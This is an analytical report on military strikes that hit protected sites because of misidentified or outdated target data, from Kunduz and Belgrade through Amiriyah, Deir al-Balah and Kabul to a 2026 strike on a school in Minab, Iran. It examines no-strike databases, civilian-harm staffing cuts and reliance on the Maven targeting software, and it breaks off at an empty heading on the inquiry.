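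The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. MSF (2015) later reviewed the events using staff debriefings, e-mails, phone records and satellite images. Common Dreams (2015), citing this review, reports that MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan authorities again on 29 September, and both confirmed receipt. On 2 October, staff put MSF flags on the roof.

By then US special forces had fought their way into the city and were defending the provincial police chief's compound. They had slept little for almost four days. Afghan special forces planned to clear another compound that night, which belonged to the Afghan intelligence service but was under Taliban control. It was about 500 metres from the Americans, who could not see it.

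The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so its crew missed the mission briefing and lacked the information it would normally carry. One of the aircraft's main communications systems then failed on the way. Over Kunduz, the crew had to avoid a threat from the ground, and its defensive measures made it harder to locate targets precisely. The attack then developed as follows:

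1. A controller with the ground force radioed the coordinates of the intelligence compound. The crew plotted them and found the middle of a field.
2. The crew searched nearby and noticed a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The controller checked with the ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and then confirmed it as the target.
3. The crew reported nine men in the compound. The controller replied that they were hostile because the Taliban held the site, which violated the command's tactical guidance.
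4. The aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate, and a crew member entered the coordinates again. This time they led to the real target, about 400 metres from the hospital.
5. Now unsure, the crew asked for a description. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. The hospital roughly fitted, and the crew went back to it.
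6. The crew asked whether the building to hit was T-shaped. The controller had never seen the target and relied on the Afghans' description, but said yes and cleared the crew to fire.

The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before opening fire at 2:08 a.m. It fired 211 rounds in about half an hour, though Common Dreams reports that the attack lasted at least an hour. MSF made at least 17 calls to Afghan, US and UN officials to try to stop it. The first warnings reached US commands at 2:19, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to realise that the gunship was firing on the hospital. Investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

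The crew never compared the hospital's coordinates with the no-strike list. U.S. Central Command found that the crew had no ready access to the database during the strike. Several headquarters knew where the hospital was, but the crew did not send any of them its coordinates until seconds before firing. An earlier message might have let someone recognise the location, although the failed communications system would have made this harder.

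The accounts also differ on how visible the hospital was. MSF had its flags on the roof, while the US investigators found no internationally recognised medical symbol, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. Both may be true, since a crew watching a dark roof through sensors may not recognise a charity's flag as marking a hospital.

The hospital's entry was up to date. The database could have prevented the attack only if someone had searched it for the place the crew was actually looking at, rather than just the coordinates of the intended target. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan later recommended a written targeting procedure covering how to use the no-strike list and what each headquarters was responsible for.

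### How aid agencies notify armed forces

Aid agencies working in a war commonly send the coordinates of their sites to every force that might attack, directly or through the United Nations. MSF used both routes in Kunduz. According to its account, quoted in Gawker's *U.S. Warplane Gunned Down Doctors Without Borders Staffers Fleeing Burning Hospital*, Pentagon and US Army representatives assured it that they had passed the coordinates to the right people, and a UN intermediary confirmed sending them to the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan. MSF said the Afghan interior ministry confirmed receipt orally.

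None of these replies showed that an aircrew would have the information when they needed it. An agency can confirm that a headquarters received its message, but it cannot test whether a pilot can look up the site during a mission at night.

The practice also has limited coverage, because it suits international organisations with military contacts and staff who can keep a list of sites up to date. A state school in a country that the United States may attack has no obvious way to notify the Pentagon, and its government may not want to help a possible enemy map the area around a base. Agencies may also hesitate to share coordinates if they fear that a force will use them to plan an attack on their sites.

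Notifications also go out of date, because clinics move and projects close. The Joint Chiefs ask for a site's outline and how long the site is expected to be occupied. Staff could use that estimate to decide when to check again.

A site is protected even if nobody has notified the attacking force about it. But once the force has been notified, its ignorance is much harder to excuse, because it already had the information and verifying the target would have meant looking it up.

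### The civilian-harm staff

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to reduce civilian harm and respond better when it happened. Military Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) traces the effort to two reviews that began in 2021, one of a 2019 strike that killed dozens of civilians in Baghouz, Syria, and one of the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. A 52-page instruction followed in December 2023 and assigned duties to everyone from the Pentagon's leaders to the regional commands. According to Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the department hired about 166 people for the work.

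These staff worked with commanders on target planning. According to Bowman and colleagues, they checked that targets were military, helped compile no-strike lists, warned of dense populations and suggested smaller or more precise weapons. Checking the target's identity may have been the most valuable of these tasks. Crootof, a law professor, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. The same research found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that such care makes forces less effective, though it does not prove that the care caused the success.

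After Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025, the department cut this workforce by about 90 percent. Crootof writes that the department eliminated the positions and closed the institutions, but Bowman and colleagues describe a drastic reduction that left a few people in place, including one at Central Command. If the 90 percent applies to the original 166 posts, about 17 remained. A US official told Bowman and colleagues that central funding was also gone and that commands were paying for analysts from their own budgets.

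The written policy remained in place after most of the staff had gone. In August 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, sent Congress its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). The report presents the 2023 instruction as still in force, including the requirement that regional commands set up cells to assess civilian harm before and during a conflict, but it gives no staffing figures. The cells' main task is to establish whether a strike harmed civilians, so most of their work comes too late to correct the record the strike relied on.

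Even at full strength, 166 people across the whole department were too few to recheck every target record, but they could press commands to recheck the riskiest ones, such as the record for a building that stood beside a base and that nobody had examined for years.

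## What went wrong in earlier strikes made on outdated information?

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. The crew hit the coordinates in their orders, where planners believed a Yugoslav military supply agency had its headquarters.

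Belgrade is the best documented of the four strikes compared here. Outdated information played a different role in each strike, and almost none in Kabul.

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Amiriyah (Baghdad), 1991 | Deir al-Balah (Gaza), 2019 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers believed | The building was a military supply office | A former shelter was now a command bunker | The site was a military compound without civilians | A driver was preparing an attack |
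| What had changed | The embassy had moved in 1996 | Families had begun sleeping there | Unclear | Nothing |
| Who knew better | Diplomats, some intelligence staff | Local residents | The family and its neighbours | The driver's family and employer |
| Which check failed | A search of databases that shared one error | Surveillance of people coming and going | Verification that no civilians were there | Interpretation of live video |
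| What followed | Faster updates, reports of embassy moves | No admission of error | A military inquiry | Proposals to counter bias |

### How the CIA located the wrong building

In June 1999, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave officials in Beijing the American explanation for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade (*State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). CIA director George Tenet gave Congress a similar account in July (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). Both men said that the method used to locate the target was bad, that databases still had the embassy at its old address, and that reviews caught neither problem.

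The intended target was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. CIA officers had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but the bombs needed coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate, so the officer estimated its position:

1. The officer found three labelled buildings on the 1997 map, two hotels and a party headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
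2. Using their street addresses as reference points, the officer drew parallel lines across to the boulevard.
3. The officer assumed that house numbers on the boulevard ran in step with those on the parallel streets, and worked out where number 2 should be.

The street numbers did not line up, so the estimate led to the embassy, which stood on a small side street about 300 metres from the directorate. Soldiers use this kind of technique to get a rough position in the field, and Pickering called it "totally inappropriate for precision targeting".

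Old information did not cause this mistake. The officer had no reliable way to find the directorate, and a newer map would not have changed that. It might have shown an embassy at the chosen spot, but even a perfect list of embassies would not have saved the people in an ordinary block of flats if the estimate had led there.

The CIA held three meetings on the proposed target, but nobody questioned how the officer had located it. The folder carried no warning that the position was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the position was accurate. The CIA did not normally assemble target packages on its own and had no written procedure for doing so. The Independent reported that this was the only target the agency nominated during the war.

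Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, told the same congressional hearing that senior officers did not usually question a target's location when they approved it. They asked whether the target was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and what else the bombs might damage. He believed they would have objected if the target folder had described how the location was determined.

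### Why the databases did not catch the mistake

Staff entered the coordinates into several databases to look for embassies and other protected sites nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away, so the search found no conflict. According to the CIA, a correct entry would have exposed the mistake.

Searching several databases gave little extra protection because, as Pickering explained, the target database and the "no-hit list" were not built independently of each other. The old address had spread from one database to another. European Command's check was circular. It compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a government mapping analyst had already put into the database, so the two matched and would have matched for any building in the city.

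Planners also examined satellite images and saw no flags, seals or other markings of an embassy. A recent image alone would not have been enough, because office buildings look much alike from above. Hamre contrasted them with oil refineries and railway yards, which analysts can recognise by their shape, and wanted a higher standard of proof for offices in cities.

Much of the press coverage blamed the 1997 US map, which showed the embassy in its old location, and Just Security still describes Belgrade as a case of an outdated map. Tenet thought blaming the map overstated its importance. He argued that city maps are out of date the day after they are published, so planners depend on databases that someone keeps current. The map did contribute, though, because the officer used it to make the estimate and it showed only an unidentified building where the embassy stood.

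### The people who knew

The Chinese embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the official list of diplomats. A 1997 intelligence report also contained it, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. American officials had visited the new building several times, and some intelligence employees knew where it was. The planners did not ask any of these people, because they were looking for a supply office and had no reason to think about the embassy.

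One intelligence officer did doubt the target. He came across the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the directorate was about a block from the chosen building. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, an article by the media watchdog FAIR, cites the newspaper's finding that a CIA analyst, apparently the same man, raised the problem with a mapping official eight days before the strike. The official tried and failed to arrange a meeting between the analyst and the officer who had located the target. He later sent the analyst six more images, which convinced the analyst that the building was not the directorate.

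On 4 May the doubting officer telephoned the task force in Naples handling the target. That evening he found more evidence for his view, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned the building was on that night's target list. He could not reach his original contact, and another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. According to the CIA, the people he spoke to thought he meant the building was some other legitimate property of the directorate.

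He suspected that the building was the wrong one, but not that it was an embassy. That suspicion should have been enough to delay an attack on a fixed target, but his doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop it. The formal reviews were also less thorough than usual because, by mistake, no one outside the Defense Department examined the target package after European Command submitted it.

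### Neglect and reform

The agencies had built their databases to catalogue targets, and embassies were not targets. Tenet told Congress that managers often cut database upkeep first when resources were tight, and that staff saw the work as unrewarding and unappreciated. He blamed years of moving people from basic maintenance to current operations more than the size of the budget.

He had known about the weakness beforehand. In March 1999, two months before the bombing, he had issued a secret strategy calling for "accurate and current databases" rather than a rush to update them once a crisis began, according to Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*. The strategy could hardly have corrected every old entry in two months, but it shows that the danger had been recognized before the bombing.

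After the bombing, the DIA and the government mapping agency set up procedures for updating critical database entries quickly. American officials abroad had to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and Washington promised to ask other governments where their buildings were. Hamre also proposed that target folders describe how analysts had located each target, which would have addressed the original error.

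The reporting rule suits embassies because diplomats visit each other and notice when an address changes. It would do little to protect a school that opened in a former barracks in a country where the United States had no diplomats. The updates to Belgrade's maps and databases also covered other protected places, but by then the war had drawn attention to the city.

In April 2000, the CIA fired one employee over the Chinese embassy bombing and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers, Swan (2000) reported in *CIA-Embassy* for Voice of America. A lawyer for one of them called the group scapegoats for a failure of the system. CIA Director George Tenet praised an official who had raised concerns early, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*.

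### China's rejection of the American account

China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake of this kind. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), the government gives five objections to Pickering's presentation:

- The United States could not have failed to know where the embassy was.
- It knew the general layout of foreign missions in Belgrade.
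- Using an army field technique to locate a target for bombing made no sense.
- The United States updates its target databases often and clearly separates targets from protected sites.
- It was inconceivable that every stage of review had missed the error.

China repeated its objections after the American disciplinary review, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000). The spokesman added that the embassy had unmistakable symbols, was clearly marked on US maps, and looked nothing like the directorate's building, which he said was half a kilometre away. He also said eight CIA officers had been punished, one more than in American reports.

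The Americans had conceded that many US officials knew the address and that the method was indefensible. The dispute is about whether the people choosing the target also knew the address. China's argument assumes they did because others in the government did. But large agencies often fail to share what their staff know, and the doubting officer's missed calls look more like confusion than a plan. Pickering also pointed out that Washington needed China's support in the UN Security Council to settle the Kosovo conflict. This makes a deliberate decision by the government less likely, but it is weaker evidence against a rogue official. Pickering said investigators had found no evidence of one.

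The *Observer* in London later alleged that the attack was deliberate. A *New York Times* investigation in April 2000 found no evidence of that, although it left doubts about the official version, according to In These Times (2000). The committee that advised the UN war crimes prosecutor accepted the American explanation that the attack was a mistake, but its ICTY report acknowledges that it relied mainly on public documents and that NATO gave only general answers to questions about specific incidents. Error is much better supported than intent, although most of the supporting evidence comes from the US government, which was responsible for the attack.

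The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

### Amiriyah, 1991: when the older description was still true

Iraq built the Amiriyah shelter in western Baghdad in the mid-1980s to protect civilians during its war with Iran. At about 4:30 a.m. on 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, US-led coalition aircraft hit it with two laser-guided bombs. Iraqi officials counted 310 dead within a week, about 130 of them children, according to Middle East Watch's *The Bombing of Iraqi Cities* (1991), an early inquiry by a branch of Human Rights Watch.

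American commanders knew that the building had been a shelter, but they believed Iraq had converted it into a military command bunker. They said they had intercepted military communications from the building and seen military personnel and vehicles there, as well as a newly camouflaged roof. They added it to the target list after noticing activity in the previous two or three weeks, so the target was well supported by the usual measure of how current the data was.

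Civilians had also been using the shelter since the bombing of Baghdad began. Fawzi Muhtasseb, a Jordanian textile trader who lost his wife and five children, told Middle East Watch that he used to take his family there at about 5 p.m. and they came home at about 7 a.m. He described bunk beds, a kitchen and a television inside, and signs in the neighbourhood pointing to the shelter. He said he had seen technicians running the generators but no soldiers.

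The US Department of Defense's 1992 *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* maintains that the bunker was a legitimate target. It describes barbed wire, armed guards and a command centre on a level below the civilians. It says Iraq let in selected people at night, apparently the families of officers who worked there, and that the coalition did not know about them.

The accounts may be partly compatible, because families sleeping upstairs might not have known about a command post below. But Muhtasseb had arrived from Kuwait only a month earlier and does not fit the description of an officer's relative. The department's account also does not explain why surveillance missed the families. General Thomas Kelly of the Joint Staff suggested that the families had gone in after dark, when nobody was taking pictures. Middle East Watch replied that they must also have been coming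 out in morning daylight for weeks.

The building's earlier use as a shelter was a good reason to check whether civilians had come back, but the planners seem to have assumed that this use no longer mattered. People under bombardment are likely to go to a place they know as a shelter. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet had already listed prior uses among the important factors in deciding whether something was a military objective.

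The Joint Chiefs later advised deleting a converted site's protected record after 12 months. This carries the same risk, because the next planner would not be warned that the site was once protected. Keeping the earlier use on file, with dates, would give that planner a reason to check the site's current use.

Within a week of the strike, a senior military source in Riyadh said that the coalition now knew there were civilians in certain bunkers in Baghdad, though attacks on command bunkers had continued. Middle East Watch asked the military to publish what it had done to verify the target. The 1992 report gives the evidence of military use but does not describe any search for civilians, and it blames Iraq for mixing civilian and military use.

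### Deir al-Balah, 2019

On 14 November 2019, near the end of two days of fighting with the Palestinian group Islamic Jihad, an Israeli air strike killed nine members of the al-Sawarkah family, several of them children, in Deir al-Balah, central Gaza. The military first said it had killed an Islamic Jihad commander, but then said it had targeted military infrastructure and had not expected civilians to be there.

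The age of the information is in dispute. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the site was on an existing list of potential targets and that nobody had re-examined it for at least a year. In an inquiry published that December, the military said it had classified the site as an Islamic Jihad compound in June 2019, about five months before the attack. It maintained that military activity had taken place there but accepted that the compound was not closed off and that civilians were present.

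Even the shorter interval doesn't establish whether the family was already living there in June. If they were, the classification was incomplete from the start, and a rule about the age of intelligence would have helped only if it made someone check for residents. If they came later, a new check before the strike could have found them. Either way, the planners had reason to think the site was military but a poor basis for thinking it was empty.

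### Kabul, 2021: live video and the wrong man

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard. Crootof recounts that the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation, and American forces had been following him for about eight hours.

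The people who targeted Ahmadi had warnings that Islamic State might use a white Toyota in another attack, and they watched his movements as they happened. They mistook his errands for attack preparations and the water containers he loaded into the car for explosives. They misinterpreted what they saw and were not misled by an old database entry. Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous facts in line with what one already believes, and identifies the same problem in the attack on the Kunduz hospital.

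The military's review also pointed to confirmation bias. It recommended countering bias in the teams that direct strikes, sharing information better, and looking more closely at how those teams check for civilians beforehand.

The analysts in Kabul were watching live when they made the wrong identification, so more recent data would not have corrected it. Someone needed to ask what an innocent man would have done differently that day. An analyst who orders a new picture of an old target can make the same mistake. If the file describes a barracks, a yard full of people can look like soldiers on parade, so the analyst has to look for signs that the description is wrong.

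### How often does misidentification cause civilian harm?

The available figures vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Conflict and sample | Who assessed it | Finding on misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1999: 30 cases of unintended damage | US Defense Department | At least 4 cases, with 14 still unexplained |
| Afghanistan: from a study of more than 2,000 incidents | Civilian-harm researchers | Half of civilian-harm incidents |
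| Iraq and Syria: more than 1,300 casualty assessments | US military | About 4% of cases |
| Iraq and Syria: sites visited by reporters | *New York Times* | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |

Hamre gave the Yugoslav figures only weeks after the war, in which NATO had attacked more than 900 targets. In ten of the 30 cases, the weapons hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a train reached a bridge just as a bomb did. Mechanical faults caused two cases. In four others, including the embassy strike, human error led NATO to pick the wrong target. Those four were 13% of all the cases, or a quarter of the 16 whose cause investigators had established.

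Hamre also said that the embassy was the only one of the 900 targets that planners had misidentified during target development, a rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, a campaign against 10,000 targets would include about 11 such mistakes. But one known case is a weak basis for a rate, and the department could count only the mistakes it had discovered, so it might never have counted a misidentified building that wasn't an embassy.

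Crootof cites the highest figure, the one for Afghanistan, but it is a poor guide to a campaign against fixed sites. Much of the war in Afghanistan consisted of raids and strikes on people, and telling them apart from civilians, often at short notice, is a different task from confirming what a building is.

The figures for Iraq and Syria come from a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2021. Reporter Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State between 2014 and 2018, and visited nearly 100 strike sites. The investigation described flawed intelligence and surveillance footage that was sometimes only seconds long. Footage that short can miss a family that stays indoors, even when it is current.

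The gap between 4% and 17% suggests that the military missed some of its own identification errors, because its assessors rarely visited the sites or interviewed survivors. However, the two percentages cover different sets of strikes, and the places a reporter can reach are not a random sample. The casualty figure may matter more. Mistaken identity accounted for a larger share of casualties than of incidents, probably because a wrong identification also distorts the estimate of civilian harm.

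These counts all group outdated records, such as an old function code, with other causes of misidentification, such as a badly estimated address or a misread video. The share of civilian harm that comes from outdated target data is therefore unknown. To measure it, investigators would have to record the age of the evidence behind each mistaken strike as well as the type of mistake.

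## How did a school in Minab come to be struck?

Satellite images and verified videos document the school building in Minab and the damage fairly well, but US officials have said little on the record, and most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from journalists' anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) published the first detailed account on 11 March, based on officials and others familiar with a preliminary military inquiry. Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, citing officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not released. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's findings in a newsletter that openly campaigns against the Trump administration.

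| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | A barrier and new entrances separate the building from the naval base | Satellite images |
| By 2018 | Painted walls and playground markings are visible from above | Satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed sources |
| After 2019 | Staff keep approving the site as a military target | Press reports, repeated by a senator |
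| From 2025 | Central Command's civilian-harm team shrinks from ten people to one | Former staff and unnamed officials; a spokesman disputes the figure of one |
| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed sources |
| Late February 2026 | An order goes out for a large opening assault | Unnamed sources |
| 28 February, 9:45 a.m. | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin | US officials |
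| 28 February, 10:45 to about 11:20 a.m. | Missiles hit the school | Images of the damage; named witnesses and Iranian officials, who disagree on the time |
| By about 7 March | A first US damage review points to American responsibility | Unnamed sources |
| April | An investigating officer submits a report to Central Command | Members of Congress and an unnamed official |
| 15 October | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon will hold the report until after the elections | Unnamed sources |

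### How the building changed

The school building stood on the same block as facilities of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and was originally part of their base. The New York Times established from satellite images that a fence was built to separate it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed and three public entrances opened. A sports field and other play areas were painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Bloomberg concluded from commercial images that the work was finished slightly later, by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, playground markings and rows for school assembly.

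This information was available from public sources. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images from the past 25 years, and Just Security notes that the school had been online for years.

By 2018 the building no longer looked like part of a base, but the images do not show when lessons began. Officials briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, and the school's opening date was unclear in March.

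The seven-year-old pictures that The Decoder described would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls had been there for at least a year. If both reports are right, the pictures already showed a school, and anyone who studied them and asked what the building was for could have recognized it as one. The age of the imagery does not explain the mistake unless the pictures were too coarse to show the markings, or the seven years were counted back from an earlier review, in which case the pictures could predate the conversion.

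### The 2019 note

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged the change in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. The Decoder attributes this account to a Los Angeles Times report, which also found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database.

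The claim comes from anonymous sources, described as "people familiar with the matter" in a news report quoted by LampLighter (2026) in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe*. Bloomberg's September account also describes the note, but it may not be independent confirmation. The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times story includes a DIA reply to Bloomberg, so Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times may have shared their reporting.

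In March, investigators did not know whether the DIA had newer information than it had passed on. The note shows that someone in the intelligence community did, although the published accounts leave the analyst's employer unclear. It is not publicly known whether the analyst also sent a data change request to the organisation responsible for the target record. If the observation stayed in the separate tool, the people who maintained the record may never have seen it. If the analyst did send a request and nobody acted on it, someone overlooked or rejected a direct warning about this building.

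### Why the label survived

People briefed on the preliminary findings said the building was still coded as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed its data to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

Repeated reviews did not correct the label. Senator Kaine, a Democrat, complained to Hegseth in a letter on 24 July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Kaine was relying on press reports, so his letter is not independent evidence.

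Part of the reason may be that few people were paying attention to Iran's navy. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and the navy became a leading target only with this war. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update and verify it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators were also examining the geospatial agency's work, according to The New York Times.

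It is still unclear whether the four intelligence agencies formally vetted the target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether it had also requested this optional vetting. Human reviewers also usually look over targets 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They can have computer vision software compare satellite images for changes, but only do so if they notice something odd. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison here.

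Where the failure lies depends on whether the agencies vetted the school. If Central Command skipped vetting, the agency with the best access to satellite images may never have had a chance to object. If the agencies did vet the school, they either approved it as a target or abstained, even though its playground was visible in commercial images.

### The bypassed warnings

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had known some of their intelligence was old. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* recounts that critical databases contained warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and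 that this contributed directly to the attack. Common Dreams, also citing CNN, describes the warnings as messages that senior officials received.

A warning of this kind fits the cut-off rule in the 2016 standards, which removes a target from the list once its intelligence is too old. The CNN account suggests that the alert worked and commanders kept the targets anyway. This is an inference, because the limit Central Command set for Iran is not public.

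It is also unclear from CNN's sources how specific the warnings were. Commanders would have known that this building needed to be checked again if the school's own record had been flagged, but they would have known only that some entries were probably wrong if they had received a general message about the Iranian target list.

A recent approval can rest on old evidence, so the warnings are consistent with the reports of repeated revalidation. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. Better alerts might have helped if nobody knew that the data was old, but if commanders had the alerts and went ahead anyway, they needed a rule that they could not waive so easily.

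### The order for a large opening assault

In the last days of February, the US military received an order for an extensive assault on Iran and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The Decoder reports that the Maven system suggested, rather than hit, roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days.

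The order left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, according to Bloomberg's sources. This time pressure helps explain why the last check was limited, but not why the building still had a military label some nine years after the separation was complete. If the targets came from preselected lists, as Kaine's letter states, staff had years to correct the entry before the time pressure began.

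People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that information sometimes goes unverified in fast-moving situations such as the opening days of a war. That is a weak excuse when the target is a fixed building and the attacker chooses when the war starts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

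### The morning of 28 February

The strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The school then decided to send its pupils home. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice of the closure and the attack, according to Airwars. One 11-year-old survivor recalled that teachers came out of a meeting and dismissed the class, and that the first missile hit a few minutes later.

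Accounts of the time differ by about half an hour. The provincial governor said the missiles struck at 10:45, an hour into the war. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher injured in the schoolyard, put the first explosion at about 11:16, and an Iranian news site put it at 11:20. The earliest social media posts The New York Times found appeared shortly after 11:30. The later time seems more likely because it fits those posts and a mother's account that a teacher had phoned at 11 to say school was closing.

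The number of missiles is also in dispute. Zakeri described two, less than a minute apart, with the first landing on the school steps. Bloomberg also reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Iran's education ministry spoke of three attacks, and the Los Angeles Times also reported three. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports only "at least one". Some of the difference may arise because the clinic next door was also hit, so a count for the whole site could be higher than a count for the school building.

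A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room and the principal phoned their parents, and that the second missile then hit the prayer room. Moving the pupils and making the calls would have taken several minutes, but survivors remember only seconds between the missiles. The doctor may have put the events in the wrong order, and the principal may have made the calls before the first missile, when the school was already closing.

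The images are strong evidence against a stray missile. Three experts told Associated Press (2026) that several munitions had apparently hit the compound, and the surrounding neighbourhood had no craters. This suggests that the weapons hit what they were aimed at. The school itself was therefore probably a target, listed as one of the base's buildings.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong but partly indirect. A video from Iran's Mehr News Agency, which The New York Times verified, shows a Tomahawk striking the naval base beside the school. The United States is the only country in the fighting that uses Tomahawks. The video does not show the impact on the school, but the school was hit around the same time as the base. The preliminary inquiry and the first US damage review also pointed to American forces.

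### How many people died?

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182.

| Toll | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, as reported by CNN |
| At least 175 | Iranian officials, in March |
| 156, including 120 pupils | The Minab prosecutor, in April |
| At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars, in October |

The most detailed official count is the prosecutor's, which consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic and an unborn child. The prosecutor said it replaced an earlier figure of 168 dead. The earlier figure may explain the highest toll. If 168 originally included adults, anyone who took it for the number of children and added 14 adults would have counted some people twice.

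Early confusion was hard to avoid. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. Airwars compiled its own list of names from public sources. It matched 152 names on the prosecutor's list to independent reports before raising its minimum count to 157. The later figures agree closely, so the best estimate is a total in the high 150s.

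Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many news reports call it a girls' school. More boys than girls died in the strike.

### Staff cuts and reliance on Maven

Bloomberg's sources blamed the strike on old intelligence and imagery, cuts to the staff who work to reduce civilian harm, and an overreliance on AI. They said these failures compounded each other.

According to Erfan's summary, Central Command's civilian-harm team was cut from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica reported the same cut but added that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. An unnamed official also told Bowman and colleagues that the command had only one such staff member. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, denied this to the Associated Press but would not give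 another number. The accounts may describe different dates. If the team had regained some staff by the strike on 28 February, Hawkins could be right about that day and the others about the months before it.

The staff cut is better established than its effect. The school kept its military label through the years when Central Command had its full team, so ten people might have missed the error again in 2026. But a team of ten would have had good reason to review the target list once war with Iran looked likely, and one person could not have checked much of it.

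The cuts also affected the no-strike list, the register of protected sites. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024 and led its work on harm assessments, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and were discussing how to update it, but that this work stopped when the office shrank. Bryant is one of the few sources in this story to speak under their own name, but he is also a critic who lost his job in the cuts.

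The finding about AI concerns Palantir's Maven system, which helped staff build and vet lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Whether that makes the software a cause of the strike is disputed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be at fault, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Either way, if some staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves.

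### The inquiry

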